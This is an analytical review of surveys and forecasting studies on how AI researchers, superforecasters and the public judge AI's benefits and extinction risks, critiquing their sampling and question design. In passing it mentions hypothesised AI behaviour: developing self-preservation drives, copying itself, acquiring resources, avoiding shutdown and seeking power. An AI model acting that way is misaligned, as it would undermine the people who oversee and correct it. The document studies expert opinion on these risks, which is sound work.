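Dietterich and Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher in Amsterdam, objected to the questions. Dietterich pointed out that some questions require people to assume that HLMI will exist, and thought that almost any answer to these could support an alarming conclusion. Van Erven regretted taking part because the survey invited speculation about extinction without specifying how it would happen.

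Grace replies that the survey covers much more than extinction. Half of the respondents considered everyday risks such as misinformation and inequality before extinction was mentioned, even as an example. The results also address part of the criticism. Only the five-outcome question assumes HLMI, and it produced the lowest estimates of the four. The loss-of-control version gives at least a rough mechanism and produced the highest estimates, so van Erven's remedy might have made the results more alarming. Neither result shows whether asking about extinction at all makes people take it more seriously. AI Impacts could test this by asking one random group an open question about what they expect from AI and counting how many mention extinction.

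The FAQ also rejects the suggestion that such work couldn't pass peer review. The *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* published the near-identical 2016 survey and, in October 2025, the 2023 one. Reviewers can confirm that the methods are sound, but they don't know what the people who did not reply think.

Dietterich's most basic objection, which would apply even if everyone had replied, is that most respondents probably don't analyze the risk carefully before giving a number. He would prefer to fund research that assesses each risk and benefit. Grace largely agrees about the numbers, which she calls rough estimates that should prompt more serious analysis. She defends collecting them partly because they disprove the old claim that nobody who works in AI worries about extinction. She also argues that governments have to decide whether to speed up or regulate AI before anyone has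 a reliable model of the risk. They already rely on somebody's guesses, and she would rather they knew those of a few thousand researchers.

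## Surveys that ask researchers to weigh benefits against risks

In the summer of 2024, a team at University College London (UCL) asked AI researchers whether AI's benefits outweigh its risks. Of the 4,260 respondents whose answers the team analysed, 54% saw more benefits, 33% thought the two were equal and 9% saw more risks. Asked in an open question what worried them most, only about 3% named existential risk. Five months later, half of the researchers who answered an AI Impacts survey gave an extinction-level outcome at least a 10% chance. The same researchers could honestly have given both sets of answers, because the UCL team did not ask how likely AI is to wipe out humanity.

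### Whom the UCL team asked

For *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues drew their sample from arXiv, an online repository where researchers post papers, often before peer review. They collected 43,325 papers posted between January 2020 and February 2024 under AI, machine learning, computer vision and language. These papers had 165,226 authors. The team emailed 99,516 of them, chosen at random, sent two reminders and offered no payment.

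This sampling frame is much wider than AI Impacts' six publication venues, and includes scientists in other fields who apply AI and social scientists who study it. The team chose the repository partly because researchers in companies and the public sector use it, but 77% of respondents worked at universities or research organisations.

The published response rate of 7.6% counts all 7,595 people who started the questionnaire. Only 5,318 finished it, and the final dataset includes 4,260, or 4.3% of those invited. Katja Grace of AI Impacts presumably based her figure of 4% on this. O'Donovan and colleagues assume that people interested in such questions were more likely to reply. Unlike AI Impacts, they do not report comparing respondents with non-respondents, so the direction of any bias is unknown.

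### 54%, 87% or 42%

O'Donovan and colleagues write that 87% of researchers think the benefits outweigh or balance the risks. Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* separates that total into 54% who think the benefits outweigh the risks and 33% who think the two are balanced. If the 33% are instead grouped with those who think the risks outweigh the benefits, that total is 42%. The middle group could also be counted on either side in Pew and Elon's canvassings.

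The researchers were much more hopeful than the British public, whichever total one uses. In a 2023 survey by the UK's Office for National Statistics, 57% of adults thought the benefits outweighed or balanced the risks, and 28% thought the risks were greater. More than a third of the public did not think AI could have a positive impact on people's lives, compared with fewer than 1% of the researchers.

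Someone could choose "equal" because both the benefits and the risks seem enormous, or because both seem trivial. O'Donovan and colleagues cite a survey of 2,352 AI scientists that helps separate these views. Luye Bao and colleagues classed 41% of those scientists as ambivalent, seeing both high risks and high benefits, and only 0.2% as indifferent. If the UCL respondents were similar, few of the 33% who chose "equal" thought AI would make little difference.

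The question also leaves people to decide how to weigh a small chance of disaster against a large chance of progress. A researcher who expects AI to cure many diseases but sees a 10% chance that it will end human control of the future could reasonably choose any of the three answers.

### Why 3% and 51% can both be true

The open question was "What one thing most worries you about AI?", and 3,718 people answered it. The team tried topic-modelling software, found the results unhelpful, and sorted the answers by hand. One member drafted categories from a tenth of the answers, and the team then settled on 51. Each answer could go into up to three categories, so the shares add up to about 137%. The table shows some of the most common categories and those closest to an extinction-level outcome.

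| Main worry | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Incorrect or inappropriate use | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Jobs | 7.1% |
| Hype | 5.1% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |
| Nothing | 1.4% |
| Disempowerment | 1.0% |

The 3.4% is about 126 people. Karanam, who did most of the sorting, writes in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that this figure "doesn't tell the full story", because a larger group worried about controlling future AI or aligning it with human values. AI Impacts' question also covers permanent disempowerment, so a fair comparison would include some of the answers under "alignment and control" and "disempowerment". Together with existential risk, these categories make up at most 8.4%.

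The categories also mostly record the cause of a harm and give little information about its size. Someone who fears that terrorists will use AI to design a virus that kills nearly everyone would probably be counted under malicious use. Karanam notes that few of the people who wrote about misuse described a specific case, so nobody can tell how many had a catastrophe in mind.

Even 8.4% is far below the 51% that Portfolio reports for AI Impacts' respondents in December 2024, and most of the remaining gap probably comes from the type of question. An open question with room for one worry measures what comes to mind first, while a closed question measures people's judgement on a topic the pollster supplied. Suppose a researcher is certain that AI will spread fake news and sees a 10% chance that it will destroy humanity. She may well write "fake news" in the UCL team's box because she already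 sees it every day, but AI Impacts would count her among the 51%. If both surveys had reached the same people, the two results would be consistent as long as one in 15 of those who gave at least 10% also named existential risk as their main worry.

The UCL team's own results contain similar gaps. According to Tech Brew, 77% of respondents selected misinformation and fake news from a list of possible harms, but only 8.8% named misinformation as their main worry in the open question. Similarly, 65% selected the use of personal data without consent, while 4.0% named privacy in the open question. The list figures are about 9 and 16 times the open ones. The ratio for extinction is 15, although that compares two surveys. A low share in the open question therefore doesn't show that researchers are relaxed about a risk, whether it is misinformation (8.8%) or extinction (3.4%).

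Karanam's headline nevertheless follows its question with the answer "Our survey suggests not". The data support only the narrower claim that few researchers worry most about extinction.

Closed questions have the opposite weakness. Thomas Dietterich argued in Scientific American that asking for a probability of extinction itself promotes the idea that AI poses such a threat. O'Donovan and colleagues object that Grace and colleagues treat researchers as if they had privileged knowledge of the future and give them no room to frame risk differently. Few researchers bring up extinction in their open answers, which partly supports these critics. The 51% is therefore not the share of researchers who routinely worry that AI will end humanity.

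A funder who wants to know which harms researchers consider most pressing would learn more from the open answers. A government deciding whether the risk of extinction is small enough to ignore needs an estimate of that risk, which respondents to the open question aren't asked to give. A pollster could measure how much the two groups overlap by asking the same people both questions, with the open one first.

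### The complaint about a few loud voices

O'Donovan and colleagues think the extreme promises and threats that dominate the public debate misrepresent AI researchers. In an earlier version of the article, which Tech Brew quotes, they write that the range of researchers' views is "drowned out by the loud voices of a few powerful people", meaning some heads of AI companies, "evangelists for the technology" and self-proclaimed experts. They want journalists and policymakers to consult more widely, and they think policymakers and researchers should work on harms that already concern the public rather than speculate about future ones.

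Their data support the first part of this argument. Headlines about extinction give a poor idea of what most AI researchers worry about. No category in the open question reached 11%, and researchers and the British public most often selected the same three harms from the list: disinformation, the use of data without consent, and cybercrime.

The open question was only about the researchers' main worry, so the data do not show that they consider the extinction warnings wrong. A ranking of worries also cannot settle whether present harms deserve more attention than future ones, because that also depends on how bad and how likely each harm is, and whether anyone can still prevent it later.

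O'Donovan and colleagues also conclude that researchers seem to see AI as "normal technology", a phrase they take from Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. Yet 51% of their respondents agreed that AGI is inevitable, and 24% disagreed. The team did not define AGI or ask when it would arrive, so some of the 51% may have had something fairly modest in mind, but the result still fits awkwardly with "normal technology".

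Believers in AGI were more likely than non-believers to name existential risk or alignment as their main worry (5% versus 1%) and less likely to name hype (2% versus 10%). They were also more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible. Belief in AGI evidently goes with both more fear and more enthusiasm, though the fearful and the enthusiastic may be different people.

O'Donovan and colleagues' claim that "distance lends enchantment" has the least support. They use the phrase to mean that the people closest to a technology are more uncertain about it than those one step removed. To test this, they would need to measure how certain people are and include a group one step removed, such as executives or investors. Instead they compared researchers with the general public, who are much further from the technology and were far less enthusiastic about it. On a question about training data,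 25% of the public answered "don't know", compared with 5% of the researchers.

The answers are also old by the field's standards. Tech Brew points out that the team surveyed researchers before reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, had arrived.

### What language researchers thought their colleagues believed

Asking people to guess what experts think is a way to measure whether, and how much, loud voices distort their picture of expert opinion. Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2022) did this in *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, a survey of researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI concerned with human language. They ran the survey in May and June 2022, before the release of ChatGPT.

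The researchers sought responses from all 6,323 people who had published at least two papers in three years with the Association for Computational Linguistics. They advertised the survey by email, on social media and at a conference, and promised to donate $10 to charity for each respondent. About 5% of the target group, or 327 people, responded. Of these respondents, more than a third had heard of the survey through Twitter, and 58% worked in the United States, compared with 35% of the association's members.

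Respondents chose from four answers, ranging from "agree" to "disagree". Michael and colleagues left out a middle answer to make people consider which side they leaned towards. Those who could not decide could say that the question was badly posed or that they knew too little, and the published percentages exclude these answers.

For one statement, respondents judged whether it was "plausible" that decisions made by AI systems could lead to a disaster this century "at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war". Of those who took a side, 36% agreed. Agreement was higher among women (46%) and among people who considered themselves part of an underrepresented minority (53%).

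The statement drew many complaints. Some respondents thought the comparison with nuclear war was far too strong and said they would have agreed to something milder, so Michael and colleagues infer that more than 36% were seriously concerned about AI's negative effects. Others objected that AI systems do not make decisions, because people choose the training data, the design and the uses. A researcher with that view could disagree with the statement and still fear the disaster. But the word "plausible" probably raised the figure, since someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 1% might call it plausible. The 36% is therefore a poor guide to how likely respondents thought a catastrophe was. It also isn't a count of people who fear extinction, since many people might survive even an all-out nuclear war.

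As in the AI Impacts surveys, many of the worried respondents were also hopeful. Of all respondents, 87% agreed that NLP research would have a positive net effect on the world, and 23% agreed with both this and the statement about catastrophe. That 23% made up most of those who thought a catastrophe plausible.

At the end of each part of the survey, respondents guessed what share of the 6,323 researchers would agree with each statement. They chose from five ranges, such as 20–40%, and Michael and colleagues averaged the midpoints of the chosen ranges. The table shows some of the largest gaps between the average guesses and the survey's actual results.

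| Statement | Average guess | Actually agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling up existing methods can solve practically any important NLP problem | 47% | 17% |
| The main ethical problems come down to data quality and accuracy | 47% | 25% |
| NLP researchers should draw more on other disciplines | 53% | 82% |
| The field focuses too much on benchmark scores | 65% | 88% |
| NLP research will have a positive net effect in future | Under 72% | 87% |

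The guesses were much more accurate on whether AGI should be a priority for the field, where opinion was nearly evenly split. The 5% who felt completely confident in their guesses made the largest errors on average, about 21 percentage points.

Michael and colleagues suggest that pessimists may be over-represented in public discussion, which would explain why respondents underestimated their colleagues' hopes for the field. Enthusiasts may have similarly skewed estimates about scaling, since respondents expected nearly three times as many people to believe in it as actually did.

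Some of the gaps may be smaller than they look. Respondents guessed the views of all 6,323 researchers, but Michael and colleagues could check the guesses only against the 327 who replied. If people who thought scaling was enough tended to skip the survey, the guess of 47% could be closer to the truth than it seems. Using midpoints also keeps every guess between 10 and 90%, which pulls the averages towards the middle. But neither problem easily explains a gap of 30 points. On drawing from other disciplines, even industry researchers, who were less enthusiastic, agreed more often (68%) than respondents had guessed for the whole field.

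The UCL team could have used the same design to test its complaint about loud voices. It could have asked journalists or officials to guess what percentage of researchers would name existential risk as their main worry, then compared the guesses with the 3.4% who did to see how badly the public debate had misled them.

### The Cybernews poll of October 2026

Cybernews polled 103 respondents online between 1 and 9 October 2026. Playtech reports that 48.5% of them (about 50 people) expected AI's long-run effect on humanity to be good, 19.4% (about 20) somewhat negative and 9.7% (about 10) extremely negative.

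Of the respondents, 39.2% wanted developers of the most advanced systems to slow down, 15.7% wanted a temporary pause and 25.5% wanted to keep the present pace. The first two groups total 54.9%, which matches the "more than half" in Sandle's article on researchers who favour slowing or stopping. Only about 16 people in that majority wanted a pause, and the rest wanted a slowdown.

Cybernews also asked a multiple-choice version of the UCL team's question about the main worry. When asked for the greatest risk of the next ten years, 37.9% of respondents chose misuse by people, 28.2% chose structural effects such as economic disruption and the concentration of power, and 20.4% chose misalignment, meaning AI systems that pursue goals their designers did not intend. Misuse led in both surveys, but misalignment's share was five times the 4.0% that alignment and control received in the UCL team's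 open-ended question. Two years of news and a different sample may explain part of the increase, but listing misalignment among a few options would raise its share even if nobody had changed their mind.

Respondents could choose misuse as the greatest risk and still take the worst case seriously. According to Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?*, more than four in ten gave an AI-caused catastrophe this century at least a 10% chance. Nearly two thirds thought it very or somewhat plausible that an AI able to improve itself would pose a major risk to humanity within five years.

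All the participants had published or contributed to papers on AI or machine learning, including papers that were not peer-reviewed. Neither Playtech nor Alliancy explains how Cybernews found these people, how many it invited or how many declined, so the sample may be self-selected. Playtech rightly warns that the poll does not represent a consensus of the field.

Sandle writes that the survey suggests unease about the pace of AI "is no longer confined to a small group of safety campaigners". "No longer" implies a recent change, which a single poll cannot show. Other researchers were also uneasy before this survey, since about a third of AI Impacts' respondents preferred slower progress in both 2023 and 2024. That is well below Cybernews's 54.9%, but AI Impacts asked which rate of global progress would make people most optimistic, while Cybernews asked what should happen to the most advanced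 systems. In 2024, the UCL team asked researchers whether AI should be developed as quickly as possible, and four in ten disagreed while 29% agreed. Some of those who disagreed may have been happy with the existing pace.

A comparison with 2024 could not show that opinion had moved since the summer of 2026, even if the questions were identical. Cybernews would have needed to ask similar researchers the same question before that summer. The timing may also have affected who took part. Alliancy links the results to growing tension over AI safety after Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, resigned publicly and spoke of fears that humanity could disappear before the end of the decade. Researchers alarmed by such news may have been more willing to answer a poll about AI's dangers, which would raise the worried share even if opinion across the field had not changed.

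The sample is also too small to detect a moderate change. If Cybernews had polled two random samples of 103 people, one before the summer and one after, chance alone could easily have produced a difference of up to about 14 points. The polls would need roughly 400 people each to have a good chance of detecting a real ten-point shift.

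## Studies that divide experts into concerned and sceptical groups

Some researchers divide experts into a concerned group and a sceptical group to find out why they disagree. Severin Field concluded from a survey of 111 AI experts, published in 2025, that they hold two world views, AI as a tool and AI as an agent, but these were sets of related opinions rather than groups of people. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, brought together 11 sceptics and 11 people worried about AI, whom it had picked because they disagreed. After eight weeks of discussion, the groups' median estimates of the risk still differed by a factor of more than 100. The institute's other surveys suggest that the same experts can look worried or calm depending on how many deaths the question mentions.

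### Field's tool and agent viewpoints

Field emailed 1,090 people for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, and about 10% replied. Most of those he emailed had written papers for NeurIPS. He also wrote to about 100 PhD students, about 20 of his LinkedIn contacts, and AI safety researchers from the Cambridge fellowship that funded his work. Academics made up 66% of the sample, people in industry 16% and safety researchers 9%. These percentages fit a sample of 86 people, not the 111 who replied, so it probably included only seven or eight safety researchers.

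Field based his questions on 42 interviews in which Vael Gates had presented AI experts with the standard arguments for existential risk. He had the language model Claude extract the main objections and counterarguments, then turned nine of them into statements. Respondents rated each statement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). They also chose when, if ever, people should build AGI, and rated how well they knew eight technical terms.

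Field then calculated the correlations between answers to different statements. A correlation of 0 means two sets of answers have no linear relationship, and 1 means they have a perfect positive one. He drew a link between two statements if their correlation was at least 0.25 and unlikely to be due to chance. The table shows the five statements he assigned to the two viewpoints.

| Statement | Viewpoint | Agreed | Safety researchers (mean) | Academics (mean) | Industry (mean) |
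|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AIs will be tools without goals of their own | Controllable tool | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | Controllable tool | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| People can always turn off AIs that behave badly | Controllable tool | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Advanced AIs will develop drives for self-preservation and control | Uncontrollable agent | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
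| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | Uncontrollable agent | 77% (78% in the summary) | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

### Why correlated opinions need not mean two camps

A correlation of 0.25 is weak. If half the respondents agreed with each of two statements, a correlation of this size would mean that 62.5% gave the same answer to both, compared with 50% if the answers were unrelated. The other 37.5% would combine an opinion from one viewpoint with one from the other. Field's diagram also shows only the statements with the strongest correlations, which makes the viewpoints look more clear-cut than they are. For example, opinions on whether some AIs may have a welfare that people should care about had little connection with the rest.

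At least 20% of respondents agreed with two statements that Field assigns to opposite viewpoints, assuming that the same people answered both questions. 77% agreed that researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are overstated. Agreeing with both is reasonable, because someone can think that the press exaggerates a danger and still want specialists to work on it.

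He did not use an algorithm to sort the respondents into groups, but even that would not have settled whether camps exist. A standard method called k-means divides people into however many groups the analyst requests. Suppose ten people have evenly spaced worry scores of 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 10. If the analyst requests two groups, the best split is 1 to 5 and 6 to 10, with averages of 3 and 8. The squared distances of the ten scores from their overall average, 5.5, add up to 82.5. Measured from each group's own average, they add up to only 20. The analyst can therefore report that the two groups account for 76% of the variation:

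1 − 20 / 82.5 = 0.76

The scores have no gap between them, so this is weaker evidence of two camps than it sounds. The person at 5 is grouped with the person at 1, four points away, but not with the person at 6, one point away. The method would also produce three groups if the analyst requested three.

Better evidence of two camps would be a distribution with many people on either side and few in the middle. An analyst could also check whether two groups describe the data better than one, and whether the same split appears in a new sample. Averages alone can't reveal this pattern. The table shows two sets of 100 invented respondents with the same mean and standard deviation, but only the first set forms two camps.

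| | Strongly disagree | Disagree | Neutral | Agree | Strongly agree | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two camps | 10 | 40 | 0 | 40 | 10 | 3.0 | 1.26 |
| One broad spread | 15 | 20 | 30 | 20 | 15 | 3.0 | 1.26 |

The standard deviations for Field's nine statements are between 1.03 and 1.32, which is consistent with either pattern. The larger AI Impacts surveys show no sign of a gap, since their medians, 5% and 10%, are popular answers in the middle of the range.

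### Unfamiliar with the arguments or unconvinced by them

Field also suggests that some experts are sceptical because they do not know the research on AI safety. One of the eight terms he asked about was "instrumental convergence", the idea that agents with very different final goals tend to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as staying in operation and acquiring resources. Only 21% of the experts knew the term well or fairly well, about 16% knew a little about it, and 63% had never heard of it or had heard only the name. In his summary, Field wrongly gives the 21% as the share who "had heard of" it.

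Respondents who knew more safety terms tended to be less sceptical. Among those familiar with "scalable oversight" (methods for supervising AI systems that are more capable than people), 15% agreed that people can always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of everyone else. But only 20 to 25 people knew the term well, so 15% is three or four people. The safety researchers' average of 1.29 is too low for any of them to have agreed. If all of them knew the term, then 20 to 25% of the other people who knew it agreed, which is noticeably closer to 41%.

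Field describes the link between unfamiliarity and low concern as strong, but the correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was −0.23, too weak to appear as a link in his diagram. Familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in those answers (the square of the correlation).

Even a strong correlation would not show whether the knowledge or the worry came first. People who fear AI have more reason to read about its dangers, and many safety researchers presumably chose that work because they were already worried. Respondents may also have known the idea of instrumental convergence without knowing the term. About half expected advanced AIs to develop drives for self-preservation, which is a central part of the idea, although most barely knew the name. Field's results could equally support the opposite complaint. The most concerned respondents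 knew slightly less about machine learning, so a sceptic could argue that people worry because they don't understand how the systems work.

Field's survey included an experiment that could in principle separate the two explanations. Each respondent read one of four randomly assigned texts, then rated the nine statements again. Three of the texts, by Stuart Russell, Bill Joy (a computer scientist) and Leopold Aschenbrenner (a former OpenAI researcher), warned about advanced technology. The fourth was a WIRED article that did not mention existential risk. Opinions hardly changed, and Field found no clear difference between the texts' effects. He takes this as a sign that the two world views are robust, which fits poorly with his suggestion that sceptics mainly lack information. But the experiment was too small and too brief to support either explanation, because each text took less than five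 minutes to read and only 87 people, about 22 per text, continued past this part.

### The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute gave people much longer to persuade one another in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. The tournament involved 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, according to a post by the institute (2025). Superforecasters are people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, mostly about events no more than two years away. The experts specialised in various threats to humanity, including AI, nuclear weapons and disease.

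Participants worked in teams, explained their forecasts in writing and could earn money for persuasive arguments. Nobody can yet check a forecast for 2100, so the institute also rewarded people for correctly predicting what other participants would forecast. Rose Hadshar, in a post written with the institute, gives these medians for harm caused by AI by 2100:

| Event | About 30 AI experts | 88 superforecasters |
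|---|---|---|
| More than 10% of humanity dies within five years | 12% | 2.13% |
| Fewer than 5,000 people remain alive | 3% | 0.38% |

Four months of discussion changed few minds. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that participants looked for evidence that confirmed their opinions because they risked little embarrassment by forecasting such distant events. The strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts about the long term but not the short term. They also overestimated how worried other participants were about the long term.

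The experts look worried only in comparison with the superforecasters. An expert who put the chance of extinction from AI at 3% would look sceptical next to the blogger Scott Alexander, who had put it at 33% and found the tournament's figures low in Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*. Despite their low estimates, both groups gave the largest share to AI when the institute asked how they would divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to prevent existential disasters.

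Part of the gap between the groups may reflect who was recruited. A comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* quotes the full report's finding that 42% of experts and 9% of superforecasters had attended an effective altruism meetup. Another commenter notes that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. Both expert figures cover all the specialists, so the figures for AI experts alone may differ. Still, the comparison between experts and superforecasters could partly be one between people inside and outside the effective altruism movement.

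The participants' record so far does not show which group to believe. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares the forecasts with the answers to the 38 of 172 questions that had been resolved by September 2025. AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% probability to this happening by then, and experts 8.6%. Across four measures of AI progress, superforecasters had given the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%. The experts did better on AI, but four questions about test scores are weak evidence about whether AI will kill people. Across all subjects, the two groups were about equally accurate, and the more accurate individuals were neither more nor less worried about the long term.

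### Eleven sceptics and eleven concerned participants

After the tournament, Alexander suggested that many participants had never properly encountered the arguments about AI extinction, much as Field later suggested about AI researchers. The institute examined this possibility in an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes the project, and a journal version appeared as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (2025).

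The institute chose 11 sceptics who had put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 below 1% in the tournament. Nine were superforecasters and two were experts. For the concerned group, it sought 11 people likely to put the chance of an existential catastrophe above 10%, starting with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project. These rules exclude most people with intermediate views. In the AI Impacts survey of December 2024, which used a broader definition of the worst case, roughly a quarter of researchers gave a probability above 1% but no higher than 10%.

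Over eight weeks in April and May 2023, the sceptics spent a median of 80 hours on the project, and the concerned participants spent a median of 31. The sceptics read a series of essays on AI by Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy, and most attended question sessions with specialists in AI risk. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group, and the two summarised each other's views. The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. Rosenberg and colleagues defined this as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with either the population below a million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year throughout.

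| | Sceptics before | Sceptics after | Concerned before | Concerned after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.10% | 0.12% | 25% | 20% |
| Mean | 0.54% | 0.46% | 28.4% | 23.8% |
| Lowest answer | 0.0000001% | 0.0001% | 4% | 2.4% |
| Highest answer | 3% | 2% | 65% | 55% |

The gap between the medians shrank by a fifth, from 24.9 to 19.9 percentage points, almost entirely because the concerned group became less worried. Six of its members lowered their forecasts and none raised them. Three of the six cited the public and political response to AI risk, and one now thought it somewhat more likely that AI would take control without causing what the study defined as a catastrophe. That person's forecast fell because of the definition, so they may not have become more hopeful. The sceptics' median rose while their mean fell, so the direction of their small change depends on which average is used.

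The table also shows that the two groups' answers nearly met, although the institute had tried to leave out people with middling views. At the start, the most worried sceptic answered 3% and the least worried member of the concerned group answered 4%. By the end, the gap was less than half a percentage point.

Unfamiliarity with the other side's arguments is a poor explanation for these 11 sceptics' views. After dozens of hours of work, they could summarise those arguments well, but their median had moved by only 0.02 points. Field's explanation could still hold for researchers who have never encountered the arguments. The institute's sceptics had already taken part in the tournament without being persuaded, so they were unusually likely to resist persuasion again.

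### The questions that divided them

The participants also looked for cruxes, meaning questions whose answers would change their estimates of the risk. They and the organisers came up with about 250 ideas, and the institute turned the most promising into forecasting questions, mostly about events by 2030. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate the method with a sceptic who puts the risk at 1% and thinks some warning event 20% likely. If it happens, the sceptic's estimate rises to 3.37%, and if not, it falls to 0.41%. The weighted average has to equal the starting estimate:

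0.2 × 3.37 + 0.8 × 0.41 = 1.0

One of the best cruxes was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find by 2030 that a system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. A positive finding would make the sceptics more worried, and a negative one would reassure the concerned group. But on average, the answer would narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents only from 22.7 to 21.5 points, about 5%. If events up to 2030 will do so little to bring the groups together, their failure to agree in eight weeks doesn't prove that they were stubborn.

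The groups also differed on what would change their minds. The concerned participants' strongest cruxes were mostly about whether researchers can align AI with human intentions. The sceptics wanted evidence of lethal technologies or actual examples of AI systems seeking power. Near-term economic effects and most measures of AI capability, which take up much of the public debate, mattered little to either group.

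More of the disagreement was about the long run. The sceptics doubted that AI would soon be far more capable than people in every relevant way, that it would often develop goals that lead to extinction, and that it could easily kill everyone. They were also more confident that society would respond in time. The concerned group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. This disagreement reflected different starting points. Sceptics reasoned that the world usually changes slowly, while concerned participants pointed out that the arrival of humans had wiped out large mammals on most continents.

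*Why They Disagree* (2025) comes to a similar conclusion from an automated analysis of arguments about AI on the Lex Fridman podcast. The optimistic and pessimistic sides differed mainly in their forecasts and their beliefs about cause and effect, not in their moral values. But the analysis started with those two sides, so it can't show whether people with less developed views would fall into two groups.

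Whether the institute's own groups looked far apart depended heavily on the question:

| Question | Concerned (median) | Sceptics (median) |
|---|---|---|
| AI matches this definition of powerful by 2100: better than humans in over 95% of economically relevant fields | 88% | 90% |
| AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 (final forecast) | 20% | 0.12% |
| AI kills more than 60% of humanity within five years, before 2100 | 32% | 1% |
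| AI causes extinction, halves the population or makes human life miserable within 1,000 years | 40% | 30% |

Rosenberg and colleagues describe the two groups' forecasts as closer for mass deaths than for existential catastrophe. The ratio between the forecasts does fall, from about 170 to 32, but the gap grows from 20 to 31 percentage points. On the 1,000-year question, the forecasts are fairly close by both measures. That question covers a longer period and more kinds of harm, so the answers do not show which change mattered more. Several sceptics also objected to being thought unconcerned. One wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk."

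### How the harm threshold changes who looks concerned

The institute now surveys a larger group, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, about once a month. The panel had 339 experts from industry, academia and policy when *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) introduced it. That article attributes about half of the variation in the forecasts to disagreement between experts and half to each expert's own uncertainty. At least on the subjects of those first surveys, such as electricity use and AI's share of working hours, the typical panel member is evidently too unsure to belong to either of two confident camps. If the experts were divided that way, almost all of the variation would come from disagreement.

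The ninth wave, from 19 May to 10 June 2026, was about disasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the median probabilities that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. Experts gave 62%, superforecasters 70% and the general public 35%. Forecasters thought that cyberattacks and errors in critical infrastructure were the most likely causes.

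In the tournament, superforecasters had been the less worried group, and in Pew's 2025 survey the public had been far more concerned than AI experts. On this question, superforecasters were the most worried and the public the least. The samples and dates differ, so some people may have changed their minds since 2022. But the results don't contradict one another, because someone who expects a serious accident with AI somewhere in the world within 25 years may also think it almost impossible for AI to kill hundreds of millions of people.

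The institute also asked about a catastrophe of that size, in which AI causes more than 10% of humanity to die within five years. The experts answered once assuming that AI would progress slowly until 2030 and remain a capable assistant, and once assuming that it would progress rapidly and match or surpass the best humans.

| Median expert's probability that AI kills over 10% of humanity | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
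|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

For 2050, the typical expert's probability therefore drops from 62% to between 1 and 5% when the threshold rises from 50 deaths or $100 billion to the deaths of a tenth of humanity. Even assuming rapid progress, the panel's figures for 2100 are lower than the 12% from the tournament's AI experts. But the institute recruited the two groups separately, so the difference is not evidence that experts have become less worried.

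The same panel can also look hopeful. In the tenth wave, the potential gains from rapid progress included a ten-year rise in life expectancy, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*. The experts also see five times the risk of a catastrophe under rapid progress.

The Delphi study of 272 experts, conducted in late 2025, used a threshold between those in the panel's two questions. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports that, after three rounds, the experts gave 18 of 24 kinds of risk at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm within five years if organisations and governments took no extra precautions. The highest figure was 21.5%, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities such as deception or weapons design.

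The study's "catastrophic" level started at a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, but MIT FutureTech's *Severity likelihood heatmap* shows that it extended to a threat to humanity's existence. It also shows that experts had to use the highest level that any type of harm reached, so one who expected AI to cause a cyberattack with $100 billion in losses and no deaths could give the same rating as one who expected extinction. In the panel's question, fifty deaths and $100 billion in losses count as equally serious, but on this scale fifty deaths would be only "substantial", two levels lower than the losses.

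The Delphi experts still seem more worried than the panel. The panel's experts gave the smaller disaster a 62% chance by 2050 and, if it did happen, a one-in-four chance that it would come by 2031. Multiplying the two gives about 16%. The Delphi experts gave 21.5% to one risk alone, even though its threshold was mostly higher and its deadline slightly earlier. But the Delphi figures are means, while the panel's are medians. Nearly all the Delphi experts also worked on AI risk, and they could count harms to democracy and privacy that the panel's question left out.

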